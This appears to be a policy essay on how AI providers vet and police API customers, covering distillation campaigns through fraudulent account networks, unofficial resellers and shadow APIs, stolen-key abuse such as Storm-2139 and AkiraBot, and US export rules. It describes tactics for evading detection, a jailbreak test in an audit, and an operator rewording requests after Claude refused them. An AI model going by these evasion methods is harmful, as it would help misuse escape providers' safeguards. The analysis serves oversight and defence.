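The plan depends heavily on institutions, which have reasons to be too strict or too lax. A university that vouches for the wrong person could lose access for all its staff, so it may refuse to sponsor an unfamiliar outsider, much as banks drop whole categories of customer. Feldman and colleagues allow institutions to sponsor independent researchers, but an institution gains little by taking the risk. Other institutions could be careless in approving scientists, like the many firms in the shell-company experiments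 that were supposed to check their customers' identities but asked for nothing.

Feldman and colleagues accept that their system would not stop a state that sets up a front institution, or a scientist who slowly misuses legitimate access. It also can't control models that people download and run themselves. They leave appeals to each provider, which is a serious gap because they also want providers to share their ban lists. As with the card industry's MATCH list, one provider's mistake could then get a researcher barred by all the others.

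Even so, there is a good reason to involve institutions in vetting biology researchers. A penetration tester can show permission from the owner of a computer system, but influenza has no owner who could give a biologist permission to study it. Approval from a laboratory's biosafety committee is probably the nearest equivalent, although Wybitul's objection still applies to researchers in countries that don't issue such documents.

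Anthropic already treats biology separately from cybersecurity. Its Cyber Verification Program leaves the biology safeguards in place at every tier, so a tester approved to attack a power grid gets no extra help with biological viruses. For Claude Mythos 5.1, which improved on its predecessor in both fields, Anthropic announced a separate programme for life-science researchers in partnership with the US government, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. In September 2026 only US organisations could have access to that model, so even a vaccine laboratory with an excellent biosafety record could not use it if it was abroad.

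## Fraudulent accounts and unauthorised resellers

A company that wants to copy a model through its API needs a very large number of answers from it. Requesting them all through one account would attract attention, so the company can spread the requests over thousands of accounts opened under false details. It may rent these accounts from an unofficial reseller, who also serves students and programmers in countries where the provider doesn't sell. A check on each applicant can easily miss such a network, because no single account has to show unusual activity.

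### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, can save a developer a lot of work. For example, a company that wants its model to fix software better could pay programmers to write 100,000 worked solutions, or have a frontier model write them for much less. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Google offers distillation to its cloud customers but forbids them to distil its Gemini models without permission.

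Providers have a commercial reason to stop rivals from training models on their models' answers, a practice known as distillation. They also argue that distillation is a safety risk, because a model trained on Claude's answers, for example, picks up some of Claude's abilities without the safeguards around them. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distillation could pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the answers contained little about either subject.

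The law may not help a provider much against distillers. In an analysis cited by VentureBeat, the law firm Winston & Strawn doubted that copyright covers text written by a model. OpenAI's terms also give customers ownership of the answers they receive. A provider can still sue for breach of contract, but that is difficult when the customer is abroad and signed up under a false name. Providers therefore rely mainly on keeping distillers out.

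### Bans by country and by owner

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their APIs in China. According to Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* (2025), the Chinese government also blocks access, although it has explicitly banned only ChatGPT.

A ban based on location doesn't cover the foreign subsidiaries of companies in the banned region. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this a first for a US AI company. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad would find it hard to refuse.

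The bicycle shop would lose its bot if a Chinese company bought 51% of it, even if its staff and customers stayed the same, but could keep the bot if the company bought 49%. To enforce this rule, Anthropic has to find out who owns its customers. Banks often fail to do this for their own customers, despite a legal duty and decades of practice. An honest subsidiary will declare its owner and lose access, but a dishonest one can hide its owner behind a shell company.

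### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it reported further campaigns by the same three companies and four others.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
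|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | – | – |

All three companies in the February report wanted to make their models better at long tasks or reasoning. DeepSeek, whose campaign was by far the smallest, also had Claude grade answers. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model for good work during training. MiniMax concentrated on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

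The September figures are much larger, but some of the increase may be due to the better detection tools Anthropic had built by then. Either way, the bans that followed the February campaigns did not solve the problem. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool.

Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. Some of the metadata in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans. But Anthropic has not released the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of the attribution on trust. It also used its February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy it had long supported.

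VentureBeat's report on the February accusations contains no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee, saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used other companies' services to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Reuters asked DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, about the memo but got no immediate answer, according to The News.

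The US government has since backed the accusations. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). All but StepFun were also on Anthropic's list. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, a stronger claim than Anthropic's. They were careless with at least some details. They listed GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

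Attempts to extract a model's abilities also come from outside China. Google (2026) said it had frequently stopped private companies "all over the world" from trying this on its models. A ban on Chinese customers does not address attempts by companies based elsewhere.

### Why one account looks ordinary

Anthropic gave an example of the kind of request it saw during the February campaigns. The sender tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, base its conclusions on real data and explain its reasoning fully. A bank or a student could send the same instructions. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of the request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

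Request volume does not necessarily reveal a fraudulent account either. In one ten-day period Moonshot sent Anthropic almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is less than many people send a chatbot in a morning. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each, which would be a lot for one person but normal for a business running a customer-service bot.

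The accounts were identifiable by what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing, apparently to divide the work evenly. Other AI companies had seen the same people behave the same way on their own systems, which was valuable information because a distiller can split its requests among several providers.

An invented example shows why a provider needs several of these clues. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a fraudulent network, and network accounts are 20 times as likely as others to share a payment card with strangers. The odds that an account is fraudulent start at 1 to 999, and a shared card raises them to about 1 to 50. If synchronised timing is also 20 times as common in networks, finding it too raises the odds to 1 to 2.5. A third clue of equal strength raises them to 8 to 1. A provider that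 banned accounts after the first clue would remove about 50 legitimate customers for each fraudulent one. If it waited for the third, it would remove about one legitimate customer for every eight fraudulent ones.

But this calculation assumes that the clues are independent among honest customers, and often they aren't. In a university class, 200 students might use accounts paid for with the same card and send nearly identical prompts an hour before an assignment is due. A company's employees can produce a similar pattern. The provider needs a clue that separates these groups from a distiller, such as whether the account holders claim to be unrelated. Anthropic hasn't published a false-rejection rate for its bans on networks of accounts.

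Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them at once. It can also ask the holders of suspicious accounts for ID, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Its software blocks requests that it links to distillation with high confidence.

The US agencies recommend another response, which is to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The distiller may not realise it should switch accounts. But this could be worse than a suspension for a legitimate customer flagged by mistake. Unlike a suspended developer, who knows something is wrong and can appeal, a customer who receives slightly worse answers may spend weeks looking for the fault in their own software.

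Making the model harder to copy avoids some of these mistakes. Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and to a model from another US company, which they thought had weaker protection. Anthropic's safeguards protected Fable but partly shifted the problem to a competitor.

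### Student, security and start-up accounts

Anthropic said that distillers and resellers most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. It has strengthened verification for all three, though it hasn't described the new checks in detail.

Fraudsters have reason to choose start-up programmes, which can offer free credit, discounts or extra access. Providers expect applicants to these programmes to have little history, so a fake start-up doesn't stand out.

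Stricter checks are hardest on the people the programmes were meant to help. A student has no business registration, an independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them, and a new company can't produce a year of accounts. If Anthropic asks for evidence that only established organisations have, it will mostly exclude newcomers, while a well-funded laboratory can set up a company and wait until it qualifies. According to Anthropic, MiniMax had a shell company with no obvious connection to it.

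A provider could make false accounts less valuable by opening access in stages, as Stripe does with merchants. A student might start with a small allowance that rises once a university confirms the course. A network could still collect many small allowances, so the provider would also need to look for links between accounts.

### The resale market

Most customers of unofficial resellers are apparently not trying to copy a model. In a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described a large and fairly open market in China for access to Claude. Its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. They send requests to a reseller's server, called a transfer station, which forwards the requests to Anthropic through one of the reseller's accounts and returns the answers. Customers pay in Chinese currency with ordinary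 payment apps.

There is plenty of demand for Claude in China. Academics and engineers there told WIRED they preferred it to Chinese models for writing code (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*).

To Anthropic, a reseller's account looks a bit like that of a bicycle shop with a chatbot, since each carries requests from many people whom Anthropic can't see. But the shop's chatbot answers questions about bicycles, while the reseller's customers can ask for anything. In February, Anthropic described one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so banning the network would stop both.

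Resellers often charge 70–90% less than Anthropic does, even though they have to buy the access they sell. Qian gives several explanations. Resellers collect free credit, exploit discounts and divide one subscription among several people, and some use stolen payment cards. They may also send a customer's request to a cheaper model and label the answer as Claude's. They can also save every request and answer and sell them as training data. Some Chinese developers told Qian that this data was the real source of profit, but she could not verify this.

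In its September report, Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought records of conversations with Claude that outside services had logged, and that MiniMax's shell company ran a reselling service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred that MiniMax had set up the service to collect the conversations. If so, every programmer who used it to fix a bug was helping to train a MiniMax model by supplying questions that MiniMax would otherwise have had to write.

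According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek similarly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude in secret and saved the answers for training. Moonshot customers who had chosen its Kimi model received Claude's answers under Kimi's name. Some of the forwarded requests contained working passwords and confidential company documents.

Identity checks raise resellers' costs but don't put them out of business. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. People who sell their identity this way may be blamed for what strangers do with the account, and a criminal could reuse their face to open a bank account. Qian also points out that a terrorist could reach a model through the same resellers as a student, and that the provider would see only the reseller's address.

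In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) argues that this market is too profitable for the US government to dismantle, and that distillation is largely a by-product of it. He thinks penalties on particular companies would be a better deterrent, especially since Alibaba's shares trade in New York, but he doubts the US would risk a wider trade dispute to impose them.

### The CISPA audit

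Customers of unofficial resellers may not receive the model they pay for. Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, tested this in the first systematic audit of shadow APIs. They counted a service as a shadow API if it sold access with its own keys, bypassed the provider's regional limits and did not disclose its route to the provider. This definition excludes companies such as OpenRouter, which resell access openly.

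For *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues began with papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024. Of these, 2,113 had published their code, and 92 used a language-model API. In 21 of the 92, the code sent requests to a shadow API. The researchers then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects using the same addresses, checked those projects for new shadow APIs, and repeated the search until they found no more.

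Zhang and colleagues ended up with 17 services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where they could not buy access directly. Individuals who did not properly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four had closed by the time the team wrote up the study, and researchers who had relied on those four could no longer repeat their own experiments.

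The 17 services came from published code, so they may not be typical of what programmers and hobbyists use. The researchers tested only three of them, chosen partly for popularity. They bought access to eight models from each service and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. This gave 24 endpoints, each being one model sold by one service.

The worst result was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Other models' accuracy fell much less, and a few did about as well as they did through the official APIs. A researcher who happened to choose Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, would have had no warning of the drop.

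Across the 24 endpoints, the researchers found no clear relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, although the sample was small.

### What a failed fingerprint means

The researchers also tried to identify the model behind each endpoint by fingerprinting, in which they sent a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. An endpoint failed if its answers most closely matched a different model from the one advertised. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than they should have.

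A failure is good evidence that something is wrong with the endpoint. When the researchers tried the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly failed 3% of the honest ones. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 shadow endpoints would fail by mistake, on average.

But a failure doesn't establish which model the customer got. Two services sold what they called GPT-5, and the closest match for both was GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download. Yet these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics test. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would normally do far worse, so the services may have used another model that was not in the researchers' database.

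Nor does every failure mean that the customer got something worse. The 11 failures fall into three groups:

- Four endpoints most resembled a small model from another company.
- Three resembled a different version of the DeepSeek model that the customer had ordered.
- Four resembled a larger or newer model from the right company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini.

A customer of the last group of services might be pleased to get GPT-5 after ordering GPT-5 mini, but a scientist wouldn't be, because a paper that reported those answers as GPT-5 mini's would be wrong. One of these services also charged about seven times the official price of the older Gemini model it claimed to sell.

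A failure doesn't prove that the seller intended to cheat, either. A reseller may buy from another reseller who made the switch.

An endpoint can pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly, so a customer who checked only the fingerprint would miss the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, including on the endpoints that failed so badly at medicine. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with less time to reason, which would save money without changing its style, but they couldn't confirm this.

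These errors can also distort research on AI safety. In one test, the researchers used a known technique for getting models to answer harmful requests. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the shadow versions scored about 0.67. Someone who tested the model through a shadow API would have thought it considerably safer than it was.

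### What exclusion does to researchers and to detection

Providers have a reasonable case for excluding companies that might pass a model's abilities to a hostile government. Anthropic gives Mythos only to approved customers and has not observed any attempt to distil it, so strict limits on access can apparently work. But to get the same result for its ordinary models, Anthropic would have to vet every user just as strictly, and few of them could qualify.

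The regional bans on ordinary models stop fewer people. A Chinese laboratory with money and staff can rent thousands of accounts. A doctoral student in the same city may buy from a reseller, get the wrong model and publish mistaken results, and can lose access suddenly when the provider bans the reseller. The student's requests also make the reseller harder to detect, because it can mix this steady, ordinary traffic with a distiller's.

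If students had a legitimate way to buy access, fewer honest customers would use resellers. Misuse would then be more common among resellers' remaining accounts, so the provider could act on them with fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest academic discounts, sponsored research access and collaborations in which a co-author in a supported country runs the queries. They also want providers to offer a simple way to verify that an endpoint runs the advertised model.

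Education programmes were already among fraudsters' favourite ways to get access, so sponsored access would need limits. If a provider allowed each approved researcher 10,000 exchanges, MiniMax would have needed 1,300 approved researchers to collect the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. A network that can run 20,000 accounts could easily run 1,300, but getting universities to vouch for that many false researchers would be considerably harder than opening accounts with disposable email addresses.

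Official access wouldn't attract everyone, because some customers use resellers for their low prices, and no provider is likely to match a 90% discount subsidised by stolen cards and the sale of private conversations. For a researcher who doesn't need the best model, running a downloadable one on their own computers is safer than using a reseller, because they know which model they are using and nobody can take it away halfway through the experiment.

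## Misuse through paying accounts and stolen keys

Distillers and resellers need thousands of accounts, so a provider has many chances to link them. But a spammer may need only one account, and a thief can use somebody else's. For this kind of misuse, the main questions are who notices it, how long that takes, what gives it away, and whether a check at sign-up would have stopped it.

### AkiraBot

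From at least September 2024, a program called AkiraBot used the contact forms and chat windows on small businesses' websites to advertise a dubious service that promised better search rankings. *AkiraBot*, by the security firm SentinelOne, analyses copies of the program and its logs that the firm's researchers found.

AkiraBot copied text from a website and sent it, with an outline of a sales pitch, through OpenAI's API to gpt-4o-mini, a small, cheap model. The model wrote a short message that mentioned what the business did. A bicycle shop might have received a compliment on its range of brake pads, followed by an offer to bring it more customers. No two messages were the same, so a spam filter that looked for repeated text would probably miss them.

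The logs from January 2025 listed more than 80,000 websites that the program had spammed and 11,000 where it had failed. SentinelOne counted more than 420,000 targeted websites across all the logs.

OpenAI disabled the key involved after SentinelOne shared its research. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* says the activity went unnoticed for four months, roughly the time between the oldest files and the January logs. But SentinelOne found signs of activity up to its April 2025 report, so OpenAI may have missed the spammers for about seven months.

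The requests were fairly inconspicuous. The 80,000 messages written over four months averaged about 670 a day, or one every two minutes, and each was a polite piece of marketing. OpenAI could have noticed the same instructions arriving repeatedly with text from a different business each time, but an honest agency that writes sales emails might send similar requests. OpenAI couldn't see that the messages were going to people who hadn't asked for them, or that the program was getting past websites' CAPTCHAs.

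The website owners, by contrast, saw the spam but not the account that produced it. SentinelOne could connect the spam to the account because the spammers had left two OpenAI keys in their code.

SentinelOne doesn't say who owned the accounts behind those keys. Futurism thought the spammers were "almost certainly paying" for access, which is plausible, but they could also have stolen the keys. If the accounts were their own, an ID check would have given OpenAI a name to investigate but no reason to refuse them. A business check might have found reviews complaining of spam, although these were hard to spot among many five-star reviews, some of which SentinelOne suspects the spammers wrote.

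OpenAI would have learned little by asking about the purpose at sign-up, because "personalised marketing messages" was a true description. It could more usefully have asked later, once the account had generated thousands of messages to different businesses, how the customer delivered them and whether the recipients had agreed to receive them. A spammer can lie, but an agency with real clients should find it easy to provide evidence.

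### Storm-2139

Microsoft was more selective about who could use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Customers had to meet eligibility criteria and provide accurate names, locations and contact details. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that some customers' keys were being used to generate prohibited images, and its investigation found that the keys had been stolen. The customers whose keys were stolen included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

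Microsoft calls the group responsible Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group's members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. A user typed a description of a picture into a simple program. The group's server sent the request to Microsoft with a stolen key, so the user needed no technical skill. Microsoft alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

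Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024. Two months later it named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

The first misuse that Microsoft dates was on 26 July 2024, so the company noticed within days. But it also says the group planned the scheme before July, and it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys, so the thefts may have started much earlier.

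Stopping the misuse took longer than noticing it. The group kept using stolen keys until September, when Microsoft cancelled and replaced the affected customers' credentials. Microsoft doesn't explain the delay. One difficulty with cancelling a key is that the customer's own product stops working until someone installs a new key.

Microsoft noticed the prohibited content before it knew that strangers were using the keys. A filter for sexual or violent content can miss someone who steals a key to get free programming help, though that theft costs the customer just as much money. Microsoft later identified three more people, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who had used the group's tools but did not seem to have made anything prohibited.

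Stricter vetting of the account holders would not have helped, because they were real companies and Microsoft already knew who they were. Vetting can also make a customer's key more valuable to a thief. Microsoft lets some approved customers loosen its content filters, and lets others turn off abuse monitoring, so that Microsoft stores none of their prompts. A thief with one of those customers' keys might get the same privileges.

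A court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and some posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft considers this reaction a sign of deterrence. Microsoft also told the court that the defendants would probably resume if they got more keys, and that one of them had built a version of the tools to work with what appeared to be stolen Google credentials.

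### What customers can do to protect their keys

Developers often expose keys by leaving them in published code. Criminals search for these keys systematically. Anthropic found that one criminal had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and other secrets. Some stolen keys end up with unofficial resellers.

Microsoft advises customers to check code before publishing it, avoid storing keys unencrypted, track who has access to them and replace them regularly. For finished products, it recommends its log-in system, Entra ID, which lets a company control access by role. But keys are still the default for most Azure services, so a small business without a security specialist will probably use one. Microsoft could protect more of these customers by changing the default than by repeating the advice.

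The more often a customer replaces its key, a practice known as key rotation, the less time a thief has to use a stolen copy. If the bicycle shop replaces its key every 30 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 15 days on average. With weekly replacement, the average falls to three and a half days. Replacing the key doesn't help if the thief still has access to the computer where the shop keeps its keys, because they can copy the new one. Anthropic describes malware that keeps sending criminals a victim's new log-ins after the victim has reset the old ones.

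A spending limit also caps the damage. Suppose the shop's bot normally costs $40 a month and the owner sets a limit of $60. A thief can add only about $20 to the normal bill, but once spending reaches the limit, the bot stops answering customers until the owner steps in or the month ends. An alert at $50 would give the owner time to replace the key first, if they read it. The shop should therefore use both, with the alert set well below the limit.

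Neither measure would catch a thief who uses a stolen key very little. Anthropic described a hacktivist who spread requests over several stolen keys, so that they blended in with the owners' traffic. Restricting a key to the shop's own server, as OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, would work better against this, because even a single request from the thief would come from the wrong address.

### Cases from the providers' own reports

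OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on misuse they have stopped. Many cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) involve only ChatGPT accounts, and Anthropic often refers to "an account" without saying whether the person used the chat product or the API. The five cases below are clearer because each involves an API customer, a stolen key or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The last column is a judgement based on the published facts.

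| Case | How the person or group got access | Reported duration | How the provider found it | Would a sign-up check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scam in Cambodia (OpenAI) | ChatGPT accounts and one API customer | Not given | Not given | Probably not |
| Data theft and extortion (Anthropic) | Own accounts, then a victim's stolen key | About three weeks on the stolen key | Not given | Not on the stolen key |
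| French-speaking hacktivist (Anthropic) | Stolen keys | One month | Not given | No |
| Fake news in Bangladesh (Anthropic) | 29 accounts, with software that called the API | Not given | Internal investigation | Perhaps |
| Election manipulation in Malaysia (Anthropic) | Account using Claude Code | Not given | Internal detection | Probably not |

The romance scam targeted young men in Indonesia through a fake dating service. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to Telegram, a messaging app, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of invented tasks. OpenAI thinks the scheme probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, though the estimate relies mainly on what the scammers wrote.

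The scammers were careless in what they told ChatGPT. One asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others had it write daily reports on how much money they hoped to take from each victim. OpenAI doesn't say whether it first noticed these conversations or the API traffic. If the gang had used only the API, OpenAI would have seen the chatbot's flirtatious conversations but few of these admissions, and might have assumed the chatbot belonged to a dating company.

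In the two cases with stolen keys, the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's. The extortionists, suspected affiliates of a group called ShinyHunters, took a key from a victim's software supplier and used it to attack other organisations. The hacktivist targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform alone.

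The Bangladeshi case is the best argument for an ID check. One person used 29 accounts, partly to avoid Anthropic's limits and detection, to generate at least 300 invented news stories supporting a political party. Under a rule like OpenAI's, which lets each person verify only one account, they would have needed 28 other people with acceptable documents. They could still have run a smaller operation from a single account.

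The Malaysian operation would probably have passed a business check, because a reviewer would have seen a real company with a respectable purpose. Anthropic linked the operation to a technology company in Istanbul that sold its platform as a defence against disinformation. The company used Claude Code to build controls for about 1,000 fake social media accounts, and requested a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Claude refused some of the company's requests once their nature became clear, but the company reworded them and continued building.

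Few of Anthropic's cases began with a lead from outsiders, whereas the AkiraBot case did. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in the same report through its own detection systems and investigations. A tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya, and a tip from a group of researchers led it to one in the Central African Republic. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose which cases to publish.

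### Legitimate customers who lose access

A provider that acts on suspicious traffic will sometimes suspend an honest customer. A marketing agency working with its clients' permission could send requests that look like AkiraBot's, and a company whose key was stolen will at first seem responsible for whatever the thief produces with it.

Microsoft's procedure offers such a company some protection. Its software looks for harmful content and patterns of use that suggest abuse, and an employee may then review what it flags. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. An email about pictures the company never made may also alert it that its keys have been stolen.

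However, the procedure makes an exception for severe or recurring abuse, and a thief may well commit such abuse. Microsoft could then cancel the stolen key immediately and issue a new one, which would stop the thief without shutting out the customer. It should suspend the whole account only if the abuse continues under the new key or other evidence points to the customer.

Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, but the total number of mistaken bans is very uncertain. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved to be banned, the successful appeals may account for nearly all the mistakes. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans were mistakes. The second figure is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, but the published totals don't allow a better estimate.

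A mistaken ban usually harms an API customer more than a chat user, because it cuts off everyone who uses the customer's product. A separate count for API customers, along with how long Anthropic took to restore their access, would be more useful to a developer deciding whether to rely on Claude.

Even when a provider admits a mistake, fixing it may take time. OpenAI, for example, told Daybreak users to reapply after its own error. Because OpenAI had already approved these users, it would have been fairer to restore their access first and ask for any missing information afterwards.

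### Why public cases don't give a detection rate

The public cases are only those that somebody found and decided to publish, so they don't show what share of misuse a provider catches. Suppose one provider has 1,000 accounts misusing its models and another has 200. Each finds 100 and describes the ten most interesting in a report. The two reports would look equally impressive, although the first provider caught 10% of these accounts and the second caught 50%.

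Anthropic says its published cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a much larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They found that 80% had misused Claude Code. Accounts that used only the chat product, only the API or only coding tools posed about the same level of risk.

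But the sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify the hacking techniques involved. A coding agent leaves a long record of commands and files, so its users may have been more likely to qualify than people who asked a few questions in a chat. The 80% figure may therefore overstate Claude Code's share of all misuse.

Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. They think attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

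Reported durations also probably understate the typical time to detection. AkiraBot's four to seven months and the hacktivist's one month come from operations that have ended, and operations still running undetected don't appear in any report.

Misuse discovered by outside researchers can be used to make a rough estimate of how much a provider misses. If researchers find 20 accounts misusing a model and the provider has already banned five of them, it caught 25% of that group. At that rate, a provider that has banned 100 such accounts may have about 400 in total. AkiraBot would count as a miss, but one case is far too few to calculate a rate.

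The estimate assumes that outsiders and the provider are equally likely to find any given account, which is doubtful. Researchers can find spam on thousands of public websites much more easily than they can find someone quietly using a stolen key, so the method would mostly measure how well a provider detects conspicuous misuse. Still, providers could collect the necessary figures with little effort by recording, for every outside tip, whether they had already banned the account.

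## The US order of June 2026 against foreign users

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft mostly decided for themselves which API customers to check. Researchers and officials had proposed compulsory checks since at least 2023, but mainly for companies that rent out computing power. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using its two newest models, and Anthropic shut the models off for all its customers.

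### Checks on cloud customers

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. US export controls restricted sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies could still use them over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify their largest customers.

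Their scheme would start at roughly the computation used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so at first it would cover only a handful of models. A cloud company would verify a customer's registration, directors and owners, ask for the general purpose of the work, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. It wouldn't have to read anyone's code or data, because it already counts hours of chip use for billing.

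Egan and Heim preferred their scheme to a ban on Chinese cloud customers because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't recall an exported chip. They expected some customers to split a large project among several cloud companies to stay under the threshold. The scheme left out inference, the running of a finished model, so it would identify a company training a rival to Claude but not someone using Claude to write malware.

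In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, proposed a broader rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of all foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with hacking. The bureau was worried about hackers who rent American servers and quickly move to new ones, but some respondents to an earlier consultation doubted that identity checks would stop them. Cloud companies would also have to ask every customer for information to find out which ones were foreign.

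The rule is apparently still a proposal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI-training provisions in January 2025, but the identity checks rest on a separate order from 2021.

The rule probably wouldn't cover model APIs even if the department adopted it. The 2021 order concerns services that supply basic computing resources on which customers can run software they choose, but the bicycle shop sends text to a model that the provider chose and runs. The rule would cover a foreign developer who rented a server and installed a downloadable model on it.

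The government has since required customer checks for some chip exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some sales to China only if the recipient screens out banned parties who might use the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes similar conditions in individual deals elsewhere.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security went further with a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or ultimately owned from there. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim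 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it in the bureau's own unit of chip performance. Data-centre operators therefore have good reason to find out who owns their bigger customers, but the rule does not set up a general system for checking customers of a model API.

### Nineteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

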